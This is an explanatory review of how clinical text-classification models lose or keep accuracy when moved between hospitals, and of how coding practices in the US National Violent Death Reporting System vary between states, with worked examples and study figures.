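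The timing of incidents probably explains little of the lost accuracy. The models were somewhat better at predicting early violence than late violence, and violence within the four-week window may have come later in Rotterdam, where more than half of the incidents happened after the window closed. But in Utrecht the gap between predicting early and late violence was 0.046 and not statistically significant.

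Differences in reporting habits are harder to rule out. Staff in Utrecht reported 568 incidents within four weeks, excluding the first day, or about two for every violent admission. Staff in Rotterdam reported 276, or about 1.1 per violent admission. Utrecht's violent patients may have been violent more often, or Rotterdam's staff may have reported the same behaviour less often. If reporting differed, some patients counted as non-violent in Rotterdam would have counted as violent in Utrecht. That would be concept shift, which work on vocabulary could not fix. Menger and colleagues acknowledge that wards may have reported incidents unevenly but say they cannot quantify the effect.

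*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes testing a model on those patients at the new hospital who resemble the patients it was trained on. If the loss of accuracy is smaller in this matched group, the mix of patients accounts for part of it. Menger and colleagues did not run this test. It would have helped, but it would not have separated the effect of wording from the effect of reporting.

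In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied an older word-count model that finds self-harm in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at Australian emergency departments. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of sensitivity. The model scored 0.85 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where its developers had trained it, and 0.78 at Latrobe Regional Health, a rural referral hospital. Guessing would score the share of positive cases, which was under 0.02.

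Predictive terms at Latrobe included "with police" and "section 351" (a police power under the state's mental health law), while those in Melbourne included "social stressors" and "recent relationship breakdown". Melbourne had a mental health team in its emergency department and Latrobe did not, so the vocabulary may partly reflect who assessed the patient. Chen, Conway and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to documentation, but also mention possible differences in the patients and in annotation.

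### Influenza in Utah and Pittsburgh

*The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability* (Ferraro, Ye and colleagues, 2017) gets closer to a cause because it kept the labelling of symptoms constant. The study used emergency notes from Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Two teams, who were not allowed to communicate, each wrote rules for finding signs of influenza such as fever and cough. They used the same software and the same list of findings, but each team saw only 200 notes from its own health system. Four nurses, trained on a single guideline, then annotated 200 test notes from each system. They agreed equally well on both sets (kappa 0.81), so differences in annotation are unlikely to explain the results.

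Pittsburgh's program identified 67% of the findings in Utah's notes, close to the 71% that Utah's own program identified. Utah's program identified only 53% of the findings in Pittsburgh's notes, compared with 73% for Pittsburgh's own program. Both programs had a precision of 0.80 on Pittsburgh's notes, so Utah's program did worse there because it missed more findings.

Utah's program lost accuracy on Pittsburgh's notes mainly because of the section headings. Its developer had written rules for about 150 heading variants to identify the parts of a note. Those rules matched none of the 15 types of heading in Pittsburgh's notes, so the program skipped large stretches of relevant text. Pittsburgh's program ignored headings and searched the whole note. Its rules were also simpler, often just the name of a symptom, while Utah's tended to require particular words nearby. Staff at the two systems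 used significantly different language for 49 of the 70 findings, but the simpler rules mostly still worked.

Finding symptoms was the first stage. In the second, a Bayesian network classifier used the findings to calculate the probability of influenza, based on how likely each finding is under each diagnosis. A companion paper, *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* (Ye, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), moved the stages together and separately and tested them on a year of emergency visits, 182,386 in Utah and 238,722 in Pittsburgh. The table gives AUCs for telling influenza from everything else.

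| | Utah's system, moved to Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh's system, moved to Utah |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Moved unchanged | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Moved, classifier retrained on local records | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Moved, symptom finder replaced by the local one | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The receiving site's own system | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Pittsburgh's system worked as well in Utah as the system built there. Utah's system lost 0.06 in AUC when moved to Pittsburgh, and retraining its classifier on Pittsburgh's records unexpectedly made it perform even worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the retraining data, which came from a program that missed much of what the notes contained. The AUC of 0.843 that Ferraro and colleagues report for Utah's program in Pittsburgh is for this retrained version, not for the system moved unchanged. Giving Utah's system a symptom finder that worked on Pittsburgh's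 notes recovered about two thirds of the loss.

Some of this success depends on how the researchers defined a case. They counted a patient as having influenza if a laboratory test was positive, but every version of the classifier also used mentions of a positive test as one of its findings, so some of the answers were already in its input. Telling influenza from similar illnesses was much harder. On that task, Pittsburgh's system scored 0.77 in Pittsburgh and 0.75 in Utah, while Utah's scored 0.70 in Utah and 0.62 in Pittsburgh.

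The definition also depends on how often doctors order tests, because an untested patient with influenza counts as a non-case. Utah tested 3.5% of emergency visits and Pittsburgh 0.8%. Ye and colleagues checked the effect of this in Utah by also counting patients whose discharge diagnosis was influenza as cases. This raised the number of cases from 661 to 1,090 but changed the AUCs by only about 0.01.

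Pittsburgh's system also needed a day before it performed as well in Utah as the local one. On the day a patient arrived, when the first note was available for only 38% of Utah's visits, its AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.74 for the local system. By the next day, both had an AUC of 0.92. That delay is acceptable for a health department tracking an epidemic but too long for a doctor deciding whether to test the patient.

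### Readmission at four New York hospitals

A model may not work well at every hospital in a health system, even if those hospitals supplied its training data. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined ClinicLLM, which predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Despite the "LLM" in its name, it is a small model by present standards, a BERT-type model with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its developers trained it on 7.2 million notes from four hospitals in one New York health system. Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the notes doctors write when they admit a patient.

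The researchers tested the model on randomly held-out notes from the same years as the training data, and on notes about new patients from the following six months. Neither test was external, because all four hospitals supplied training data. The overall AUC was 0.769 on the random test and 0.736 on the later one. Results for single hospitals varied much more.

| | Notes used for fine-tuning | AUC, later period | AUC, later period, after fine-tuning on that hospital's notes only |
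|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| Hospital 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| Hospital 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| Hospital 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

The model performed barely better than chance at Hospital 4, although it had scored 0.709 there on the random test. A developer who ran only the random test would not have seen the problem. That test may have been too easy, since many patients had several notes and some could have had notes in both the training and test sets. Hospital 4 is also small, and its score has no confidence interval, so the exact figure should be read with some caution.

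A shortage of notes does not fully explain the differences between hospitals. When Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned on equal numbers of notes from the two largest hospitals, results were still better at Hospital 1. Unfamiliar wording is also a poor explanation. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily guess hidden words, and found almost the same value at all four hospitals (2.97 to 3.07 in the later period). The text at Hospital 4 was about as predictable as elsewhere, but readmission was harder to predict from it.

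Performance varied considerably with patients' age and other illnesses. The AUC was 0.81 for patients aged 18 to 35 but 0.65 for those over 60, and it fell from 0.75 for people with few other illnesses to 0.58 for those with the most. A model would therefore do worse at a hospital with older and sicker patients, even if the staff there wrote identical notes. Rahman and colleagues did not test how much of Hospital 4's result this explains.

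Readmission may also be hard to predict. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) includes a comparison of methods on intensive care patients from one hospital and concludes that "no method performs well" for 30-day readmission. On the same database, the paper's own system had an AUC of 0.852 for predicting death within a year. A poor readmission score at a new site may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the change of hospital.

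### Heart operations and social risk

Some models have lost hardly any accuracy when moved to another hospital. Cardiac surgery departments in the United States report their operations to a national registry, and trained staff fill in hundreds of items per case from the records. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a BERT-type model to extract the details of each procedure from the surgeon's operative report. They trained it only on reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus and tested it, without further training, at two satellite hospitals.

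On common procedures, F1 was 0.886 at the main campus, 0.887 at Hillcrest and 0.924 at Fairview. Fairview's higher score may mean little, because all three hospitals scored about 0.88 in another comparison in the same paper. The hospitals differed in their cases and surgeons. Coronary bypass made up 35% of cases at the main campus but 46–47% at the satellites, and some surgeons worked only at the satellites.

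Still, the conditions were about as favourable as a real move allows. All three hospitals belong to one organisation. The registry defines each procedure nationally, so concept shift should be small. The system first used headings to select certain sections of the report, and the headings were evidently similar enough at all three hospitals for this to work. The test also left out rare procedures. Of the 94 items the model was trained to identify, 58 occurred in fewer than 5% of cases, and its average F1 on rare items was only about 0.30 even at the main campus.

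The other success was a move between states. The Regenstrief Institute in Indiana and the University of Florida took a rule-based system for finding signs of financial insecurity and unstable housing and applied it to more than six million notes in Florida. The team first adjusted the rules to Florida's note templates and to terms for newly emerged diseases. Accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity were then all above 0.87 for both problems, but these results don't show how well the system would have worked without the adjustments.

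The sensitivity figure may overstate how many cases the system found. The system flagged about 13,000 notes for financial insecurity. Reviewers checked a tenth of these and an equal number of unflagged notes, although unflagged notes were hundreds of times more common. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of flagged notes were correct and 1% of unflagged notes contained a missed case. The reviewers would see about 1,170 true cases among the flagged notes and 13 among the unflagged ones, a sensitivity of 99%. Across all six million notes, however, the system would have found 11,700 cases and missed about 60,000, a sensitivity of 16%. Unless the team weighted its sample to allow for this, the result is good evidence that the system's positive findings were right in Florida, but much weaker evidence that it found most of the cases.

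Rules for identifying social problems do not always transfer so easily. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model* describes a system for identifying unstable housing at three US health systems. Although all three used Epic's record software, the developers had to modify the rules for each health system's data and workflow. One difficulty is that staff often imply a social problem without naming it, for example by writing that a patient sleeps on a friend's couch.

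### Which tasks travel well?

| Task | What the notes contain | Same health system? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence within four weeks | Clues to a future event | No | AUC 0.075 and 0.121 below the local models |
| Readmission within 30 days | Clues to a future event | Yes | AUC 0.70–0.75 at three hospitals, 0.51 at the fourth |
| Influenza | Mostly stated symptoms and test results | No | AUC down 0.01 in one direction and 0.06 in the other |
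| Common heart operations | Stated procedures | Yes | No loss in F1 |
| Financial and housing problems | Stated or implied circumstances | No | All measures above 0.87 after adjustment |

The table suggests that models lose less accuracy at a new hospital when they find something a clinician has written down than when they forecast something that has not happened yet. This makes sense, because "The aortic valve was replaced" means the same thing at any hospital, but whether an agitated patient goes on to hit someone depends on the ward, the staff and what they do next, and little of that is in the first day's notes. The epilepsy study is clearer evidence because it compared both kinds of task on the same Michigan notes, and extraction lost much less accuracy than judging whether patients were seizure-free.

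Utah's influenza program is an exception to this tendency. Its task was pure extraction, but it missed almost half of the findings in Pittsburgh's notes because it never processed the passages that stated them.

Sharing a health system seems to help a model transfer less than one might expect. Readmission prediction did poorly at Hospital 4 despite the shared system, while Pittsburgh's influenza system did well in Utah without one. The housing project still needed local modifications even though its sites used the same record software. A shared organisation may have similar headings and document types, which would have prevented a lot of trouble with Utah's program.

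Models probably transfer better when the vocabulary is narrow. There are fewer ways to describe a valve replacement than to say that someone has nowhere to live. But the studies also differed in how reliable their labels were. Every heart operation label had a national definition, and the influenza study had laboratory tests and a single annotation guideline, while the violence study relied on whether busy staff filled in a form. Agreement about the label could explain as much of the pattern as vocabulary does, and a handful of studies that differ in nearly every respect can't separate the two.

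The accuracy lost depends on the model as well as the task, and all of these results come from older methods: hand-written rules, paragraph2vec and small BERT-type models. Researchers have since tried other approaches, including federated training on Dutch psychiatric notes, in which institutions train a shared model without exchanging records. For the Australian self-harm notes, Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, replaced the word-count model with a system in which a large language model picks out the evidence before a simple classifier decides. Trained only on Melbourne's notes, the new system had an AUPRC of 0.887 there and 0.884 at Latrobe, where the older model had dropped to 0.78.

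At a third hospital, Sunshine, the new system scored 0.816, which was 0.071 lower than at its home hospital and about as large a drop as the older model's at Latrobe. But when Chen, Rajaram and colleagues trained the final classifier on Sunshine's own notes, it still reached only 0.824, so nearly all of the drop would have occurred without moving the model. Self-harm was rarer at Sunshine, which by itself tends to lower this score, and the AUC was 0.985 at both hospitals.

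## How is the US violent-death database compiled, and where does its coding vary?

In the hospital studies, it was usually hard to tell whether two sites had applied a label in the same way. This is easier to examine in the NVDRS, the US database of violent deaths. In every state, workers called abstractors summarise each death and code it using the same national manual, so the database contains both text and labels for tens of thousands of deaths a year.

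States compile the records, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funds and coordinates the system. Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Oregon, South Carolina and Virginia began in 2003. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, the CDC's latest annual report, by Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues, covers 2022, the first year in which all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico met the standard for inclusion. It includes 74,148 deaths outside Puerto Rico, of which 60.6% were suicides and 30.2% were homicides. The rest were deaths of undetermined intent, killings by police and others with legal authority to use force, and unintentional shootings.

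Coverage is still incomplete in California, Florida and Texas, which supplied full records only for counties that hold 68%, 70% and 63% of their populations, respectively. The CDC's *Supporting Statement* (2025) estimates that coverage will be statewide starting with the 2026 data. According to the CDC's *WISQARS National Violent Death Reporting System*, the California data came from four counties in 2017, 21 in 2018, 35 in 2020 and 32 in 2022. If a model is trained on California data from one year and tested on data from another, the two sets may come from different counties.

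### From a death to a record

Suppose a 52-year-old man dies at home, apparently by suicide. State law requires a death certificate and a review by either a medical examiner, who is usually a physician, or a coroner, often an elected official who need not be a doctor. The police write their own report, and none of these people are writing for researchers.

The three documents then go to an abstractor who works for the state's health department or an organisation acting for it. States can import death certificates and coroners' data electronically, but staff enter police information by hand and usually do the same with coroners' data. The abstractor links deaths that belong to one incident, such as a homicide followed by the killer's suicide within 24 hours, and removes names and other identifying details before the record goes to the CDC.

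The abstractor also writes two short narratives, one summarising events from the coroner's or medical examiner's record and the other from the police report. The narratives are supposed to explain what happened and show anyone checking the record why the abstractor chose those codes.

The CDC puts the average number of NVDRS data elements at 250 per incident. Descriptions of the system often give the number as more than 600, but the total could reach 600 only if an abstractor used every optional module, which the CDC calls highly unlikely. State programs must begin a record within four months of the death and finish it within 16 months of the end of the calendar year in which the death occurred.

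### How an abstractor chooses the codes

The abstractor codes the manner of death (suicide, homicide and so on) from all the documents together. If they conflict, the abstractor must, under the manual, follow the preponderance of evidence, but the code must match at least one of the three required sources. In an example from Forsberg and colleagues, a death classified as a suicide in two sources and as undetermined in the third is coded as a suicide.

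Circumstances are coded under a different rule. A circumstance is an event or problem before or during the death that investigators identified as relevant. The abstractor goes through a list and must endorse every circumstance known to relate to the death. One source is enough, so if the police report records that the man had told a friend he intended to kill himself, the abstractor endorses "recent disclosure of suicidal thoughts or intent", even if the coroner's report does not include it.

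Many circumstances have an extra field for whether the problem was a crisis, meaning that it became acute in the two weeks before the death or was about to in the two weeks after. The CDC's *NVDRS Frequently Asked Questions* lists job, financial, health and family relationship problems among the circumstances with this field. There is also a general crisis item, which North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) uses for a crisis not associated with any other circumstance, according to its *NC‐VDRS Codebook*.

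The same codebook defines a family relationship problem as one with a family member, other than an intimate partner, that appears to have contributed to the death. Suppose the police report on the invented case contains this:

> Victim's brother stated they argued over their mother's house ten days ago and had not spoken since.

The abstractor can easily classify a brother as a family member rather than a partner, but then has to decide whether one quarrel amounts to a relationship problem or belongs only under the separate item for an argument. It is harder to decide whether the quarrel appears to have contributed to the death. The brother did not say that it did, and the officer may have written the sentence down only to establish when anyone last spoke to the victim. If the abstractor endorses the problem, ten days falls within the two-week limit for a crisis.

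Two careful abstractors could code this sentence differently. They would probably agree about the ten days but might disagree about "appear to have contributed". One might record any family conflict mentioned in the report, while the other might record it only if an investigator connected it with the death. Both choices are defensible. If staff in different states tend to choose differently, the same text gets different labels, which is known as concept shift.

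The coding rules also change over time. The CDC's *About these resources* lists version 6.1 of the manual, and the CDC has described further revisions. Under one, abstractors will no longer automatically code killings by police as justifiable self-defence. Abstractors could then give identical narratives different codes in different years. The agency has also added items, including a history of self-harm without suicidal intent, so a missing entry in an older record does not mean that the person never self-harmed.

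### What the quality checks can find

As of the report by Forsberg and colleagues, each state program must have at least 5% of its cases abstracted again every year, using more than one abstractor, to find inconsistencies. The software also rejects some impossible entries, and the CDC runs a help desk, training sessions and monthly calls about coding. Before releasing each year's data, the CDC checks many variables for inconsistencies, especially those that abstractors assign, such as the manner of death, and asks states to explain or correct what it finds. The CDC's *Data Elements* (2025) includes fields for the abstractor's name and for the dates on which a supervisor checked and rechecked the incident.

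Programs recode 5% of their cases internally, which is a useful check on individual abstractors but a weak check on differences between states. If everyone in an office readily codes family problems as present, the second abstractor will agree with the first, and the office will look consistent. Detecting a difference between states would require abstractors from both to code the same documents.

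The samples also contain few cases of each uncommon circumstance. The 2022 data average about 1,450 deaths for each state and the District of Columbia, so a typical 5% sample would contain about 73 deaths. A circumstance present in one death out of 20 would appear three or four times. Even if the two abstractors disagreed about half of those cases, a supervisor could easily attribute the disagreement to chance.

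### What investigators find out

Much of the variation arises before an abstractor opens the file. Toxicology testing is one example. In 2022, 96.8% of people who died by suicide in Puerto Rico were tested for cocaine, compared with 36.7% in the states and the District of Columbia combined. A record without a positive cocaine result is therefore much more likely to reflect a missing test in the states and the District than in Puerto Rico. Forsberg and colleagues attribute such differences to local resources and testing practices.

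Investigators can also reach different conclusions from similar evidence. It may be unclear whether a person who overdosed intended to die, and poisoning accounts for 60.7% of deaths of undetermined intent. Earlier research cited by Forsberg and colleagues found that coroners and medical examiners classify such deaths differently, partly because of their training and philosophies. The manner of death that an abstractor records must match one of the source documents, so these differences enter the NVDRS even when the abstractor follows the manual perfectly.

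Information about mental illness often comes from relatives and friends, who may not know the diagnosis. A brother may well know that someone was depressed but not that they had also been diagnosed with anxiety.

Gaps of this kind could distort national figures. Among people who died by suicide in 2022 with a current diagnosed mental health problem, the NVDRS lists depression or dysthymia (a long-lasting, milder depression) for 71.7% and an anxiety disorder for 24.0%, a ratio of about three to one. That difference could come entirely from what the people around the victims knew. In a hypothetical case where the system recorded half of all depression diagnoses, one in six anxiety diagnoses, and no false ones, the two conditions would actually be about equally common.

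Investigators find out almost nothing about some deaths. In 2022, circumstances were known for 83.5% of suicides and 70.6% of homicides, and the relationship between victim and suspect was known for only 33% of homicides. The CDC accepts a state's data if at least half of its deaths have circumstance information from the coroner, medical examiner or police. When nothing is known, as when someone finds a body in the woods, the abstractor marks no circumstances and the CDC leaves the death out when it calculates percentages. Anyone training a model should leave these deaths out too, or the model will learn that the person had no family, money or health problems when nobody found out whether they did.

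### Missing and short narratives

*Not discussed* (Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of the narratives themselves. It covers 233,108 deaths between 2003 and 2017, of which 195,343 were suicides and the rest were of undetermined intent. The researchers counted any narrative under 31 characters as missing, because texts that short were phrases like "No report at this time".

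By that definition, 5.2% of deaths had no narrative from the coroner or medical examiner, 19.8% had none from the police, and about 3% had neither. A likely reason police narratives are missing more often is that a state has to build a relationship with each of its many local police departments before it can rely on getting their reports.

The gaps were not the same for everyone. These are the raw shares, calculated from the study's counts:

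| | No coroner or medical examiner narrative | No police narrative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.2% | 19.1% |
| Black | 4.1% | 24.0% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 22.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8.6% | 20.9% |

Mezuk and colleagues then adjusted for the state, the year, the place of death, whether there was an autopsy, and the person's other characteristics. Compared with white decedents, American Indians and Alaska Natives had 2.3 times the odds of lacking a coroner's narrative (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 2.95) and 1.65 times the odds of lacking a police narrative (1.42 to 1.92). Women had 1.12 times the odds of lacking a police narrative that men had, but nearly the same odds of lacking a coroner's narrative. Compared with people who had only a high school education, those with a doctorate or professional degree had 0.65 times the odds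 of lacking a coroner's narrative.

Where narratives existed and the circumstances were known, coroner narratives averaged 822 characters and police narratives 781, or roughly 130 to 140 words. A third of the coroner narratives had fewer than 400 characters. After adjustment, length differed little between demographic groups. Coroner narratives were 6% shorter for Black than for white decedents, about 50 characters or eight words, and police narratives were 5% longer for women than for men. These small differences are statistically clear because the database covers so many deaths, but eight words will seldom determine whether a model can find a circumstance.

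The state mattered far more. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that lies between states rather than within them, was 0.57 for whether the coroner's narrative was missing and 0.48 for whether the police narrative was. For length, it was 0.35 for coroners' narratives and 0.43 for police narratives. Some of this may come from differences in the kinds of death each state has, but a model moved to another state is likely to have much more or much less text per death than it had in training.

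Mezuk and colleagues also found that states newer to the system wrote shorter narratives, perhaps because their abstractors had less practice or weaker ties with local police. They did not measure what the narratives contained, and they caution that short ones are not necessarily poor. A narrative such as "Argued with brother over house, lost job Monday" supports at least two circumstances in 47 characters.

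A death record can lack circumstance codes but still have narrative text. Circumstances were unknown for 27,317 deaths in the study, but 19,816 of these had a coroner narrative of at least 31 characters. Some of those narratives may describe only how someone found the body. Others could contain details that an abstractor should have coded, but checking this would require reading them.

### The same facts, coded differently

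A missing fact and an inconsistent code can look alike in a table of results, since both lower the apparent accuracy of a model. They need different repairs. Suppose the man in the invented case had serious debts:

| What happened | Debts in the narrative? | Financial problem endorsed? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the investigators | No | No | The investigation missed the fact |
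| The police report mentions the debts, but the abstractor leaves them out of the narrative | No | Yes | The text lacks the evidence for its label |
| The abstractor describes the debts but does not think they contributed | Yes | No | Nothing, unless abstractors elsewhere would endorse them |

In the first row, the text and code agree but both are incomplete, so a model could score perfectly on such records and still undercount people with debts. In the second row, the abstractor had information that the model does not get, which Patterson and colleagues warn annotators to avoid. A state with short narratives will probably have more of these cases, and better coding would not help. Only the third row can involve inconsistent coding of information that is present in the text.

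The CDC acknowledges that coding varies with an abstractor's experience. According to Forsberg and colleagues, each state's program also applies its own order of priority among the source documents. They do not say how much these rules differ, but abstractors in states with different rules could enter different values from identical files.

Researchers have long known that narratives and codes sometimes conflict. In *Research utility and limitations of textual data*, Dang, Kahsay and colleagues (2023) reviewed 111 studies from the system's first 20 years that used the narratives. Of these, 48 checked whether narratives and codes agreed, only 17 dealt with missing narratives, and one compared the coroner's version with the police's. Researchers often trusted the narrative when the codes seemed inadequate, although Dang and colleagues found no official guidance on which to prefer.

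Researchers can reasonably trust the narrative over the codes when it plainly states something that the abstractor failed to code. They have less reason to trust it when it omits a coded circumstance, because the abstractor may have coded that circumstance from a document they can't see. Agreement between the narrative and the codes is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same person usually produces both, and anything that person overlooked will be missing from both.

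Dang and colleagues write that early participants such as Virginia and New Jersey have better-established systems for investigating deaths, and therefore more consistent data, than newer ones such as California. This is plausible and fits the shorter narratives from newer states. But the review did not measure consistency, and narrative length does not show how abstractors apply a definition.

Many researchers respond by using only states that have reported continuously, which should reduce the number of missing and very short narratives. It may do little to reduce differences in coding, because two offices with 20 years of experience can each interpret "appear to have contributed" consistently but differently from each other. Neither office's own 5% sample would reveal this disagreement, so one research team looked for it by training models on some states' codes and testing them on another's.

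## What happens when a model learns from one state's codes and is tested on another's?

Two narratives in the NVDRS describe similar arguments between a person who died by suicide and that person's parents, but only one of the deaths has the code for a family relationship crisis. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes*, use the pair to illustrate inconsistent coding, which they looked for across all 267,804 suicides then in the database.

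The coding manual's example of a family crisis is very similar: the victim argues with his parents about a school suspension the night before the suicide. But an abstractor who thinks an argument did not contribute to the death can still leave it uncoded. We can't tell from a single pair whether the missing code was a slip, one person's judgement or the habit of a whole office. Office habits do the most damage when a model is tested on another state's codes, whereas slips lower its score in every state.

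### One national model, uneven scores

The study grew out of an earlier project by some of the same researchers. In *An NLP approach to identify SDoH-related circumstance and suicide crisis*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BioBERT, a version of BERT adapted to biomedical text, on the narratives of 106,603 suicides and tested it on another 26,651. One model identified which of 16 problems a person had. Another identified which of those problems had been crises, a much harder task.

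| | F1, problem present | F1, problem was a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationship | 0.682 | 0.527 |
| Physical health | 0.835 | 0.547 |
| Mental health | 0.920 | 0.290 |

Narratives often leave the timing unclear. In one record that the researchers count as a model error, a man had been separated from his wife for a few months and was getting divorced. In his last week he told a friend he was lonely, but his wife said he had seemed much happier since they decided to part. The abstractor coded an intimate partner crisis and the model did not, but another abstractor could easily have left it uncoded too.

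Scores for crises also varied widely between states, from an average F1 of 0.700 in Utah to 0.287 in Rhode Island. Scores for problems varied less, from 0.906 in Virginia to 0.719 in Hawaii. Every state's records came from the same pool as the training data, so Rhode Island's low score did not come from testing a model on an unfamiliar state. Wang, Dang and colleagues attributed the differences to documentation practices.

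They may be partly right, but F1 also falls when positive cases are rarer, as in the invented example of two hospitals with the same model. In the 2024 study's state counts, 47% of Utah's family relationship records are coded as crises, compared with 21% of Rhode Island's. Rhode Island had only 29 such crises, so a fifth of its records would contain about six. Comparing state scores therefore can't show by itself that abstractors code differently.

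### What a different coding rule costs

A difference in coding could lower the measured accuracy of even a model that made no mistakes. In an invented example, abstractors in State A code any quarrel with a relative in the two weeks before a death as a family crisis, while those in State B do so only if an investigator linked the quarrel to the death. Of 100 deaths that count as crises under State A's rule, 80 also count under State B's, and no other deaths count under State B's rule.

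A model that has learned State A's rule perfectly will flag all 100 deaths. Scored against State B's codes, 80 of these are right and no crisis is missing:

precision = 80 / 100 = 0.80

sensitivity = 80 / 80 = 1

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 1 / (0.80 + 1) ≈ 0.89

Neither more records from State A nor a better model of its rule can raise this score, because the remaining 20 "errors" are correct under State A's rule. In the opposite direction, a perfect model of State B's rule would have a precision of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.80 in State A. Its F1 would again be 0.89, so only precision and sensitivity show which state has the broader rule.

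A disagreement of this size would not explain the crisis scores in the 2023 study. The F1 for family crises was 0.527. For a stricter rule alone to lower F1 that far, State B would have to reject about 64 of State A's 100 positives. The real model also missed about a third of the crises that abstractors had coded, whereas a model that had learned a broader rule perfectly would have missed none.

People don't reproduce the codes perfectly from the narratives either. *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial in which six experts read 28 reports and judged whether particular problems were present. When they worked without software, about 82% of their judgements were right. If the answer key was the database's own codes, as in the rest of the study, a model that matched every code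 would outperform the experts on the same text.

### Swapping in a state's own records

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested for coding differences by changing where a model's training records came from. They took each state in turn as the target state and ran the test for three relatively common crises on which the 2023 model had done poorly: family relationship, physical health and mental health.

For each crisis, they kept all of a state's positive records and discarded negatives until the two groups were equal in size. This took prevalence shift out of the comparison. They left out states with fewer than ten positives. They then split the target state's records and samples from the other states into training, validation and test sets, and built three training sets of equal size:

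- **PureOthers** has two batches of records, both from other states.
- **Others+Target** has one batch from other states, followed by one from the target state.
- **Target+Others** has the same kinds of batch in the opposite order.

The equal sizes matter because a model usually improves with more examples. If the researchers had simply added the target state's records, any gain might have come from having more data. They used both orders because the order of training can affect a fine-tuned model, and averaged the two results:

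ΔF1 = mean(F1 of Others+Target, F1 of Target+Others) − F1 of PureOthers

They calculated ΔF1 once on test records from the target state and once on test records from the other states. As an invented example, suppose PureOthers scores 0.60 on the target state's records and the two mixed sets score 0.66 and 0.68. The mixed average is 0.67, so ΔF1 is +0.07. The researchers took a gain on the target state's records and a loss on the other states' records as a sign that the target state's abstractors code differently.

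On average, F1 rose by 5.4% on the target state and fell by 1.1% on the others. These percentages appear to be absolute changes in F1 (+0.054 and −0.011). The results differed greatly between the crises.

| Crisis | States that gained from their own records | States whose records lowered F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationship | 36 of 43 | 30 of 43 |
| Physical health | 13 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
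| Mental health | 13 of 39 | 17 of 39 |

The preprint labels the first row physical health and the second family relationships, but its own state counts show that these labels are swapped. Including the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, 43 jurisdictions had at least ten family crises and 40 had at least ten physical health crises. A summary of flagged labels in the preprint also swaps the two crises.

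For family crises, at least 23 of the 43 states must have shown both the gain and the loss, since 36 + 30 − 43 = 23. For the other two crises, only about a third of states did better when the training set included their own records, and we can't tell from the counts whether any state showed both the gain and the loss.

Many of the test sets must have been tiny, so this result doesn't mean that abstractors code those crises consistently. The median state had 141 family crises, 83 physical health crises and 44 mental health crises. After balancing and setting aside a tenth of the records for testing, that leaves about 28, 17 and 9 test records. With nine records, one changed prediction can move F1 by about 0.1. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, which averages out the randomness of training but doesn't add records for small states.

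### Wording or coding?

The test assumes that two sets of records with consistent labels should predict each other equally well, which holds if the texts are also alike. But NVDRS narratives differ a lot between states, at least in length, and offices probably have their own stock phrases too. If one state's abstractors write "had words with his mother" and others write "verbal altercation with mother" (invented examples), training on the first state's records will help the model there even if everyone codes quarrels identically. So when training on a state's own records improves predictions there, the gain could come from covariate shift (different wording), concept shift (different coding) or both.

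The losses elsewhere are better evidence of conflicting labels. Seeing similar quarrels with opposite codes might well make a model worse at recognising an altercation, whereas learning that "had words" means a quarrel shouldn't.

Even so, the small loss of 0.011 on the other states' records may not be due to inconsistent coding. Because the training sets were equal in size, the researchers had to replace a batch of the other states' records with the target state's. The mixed models therefore had fewer examples of the other states' wording, which could cause a small loss even if the coding were perfectly consistent. A fourth model, trained only on the one remaining batch from other states, would have helped test this explanation. If adding the target state's records made the model worse than adding nothing, a shortage of examples could not be the reason.

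A simpler clue is the share of each state's records coded as a crisis, which the balancing removed from the experiment. Within a state, the total number of records differs between the three crises, so the totals probably cover only deaths for which an abstractor had already coded the broader problem. If so, the share shows how readily abstractors judged a known problem to be acute. The table gives these shares for the six states that began reporting in 2003.

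| | Family relationship | Physical health | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 22% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Massachusetts | 32% | 38% | 1.4% |
| New Jersey | 26% | 49% | 4.7% |
| Oregon | 13% | 16% | 1.5% |
| South Carolina | 8% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Virginia | 27% | 58% | 6.8% |

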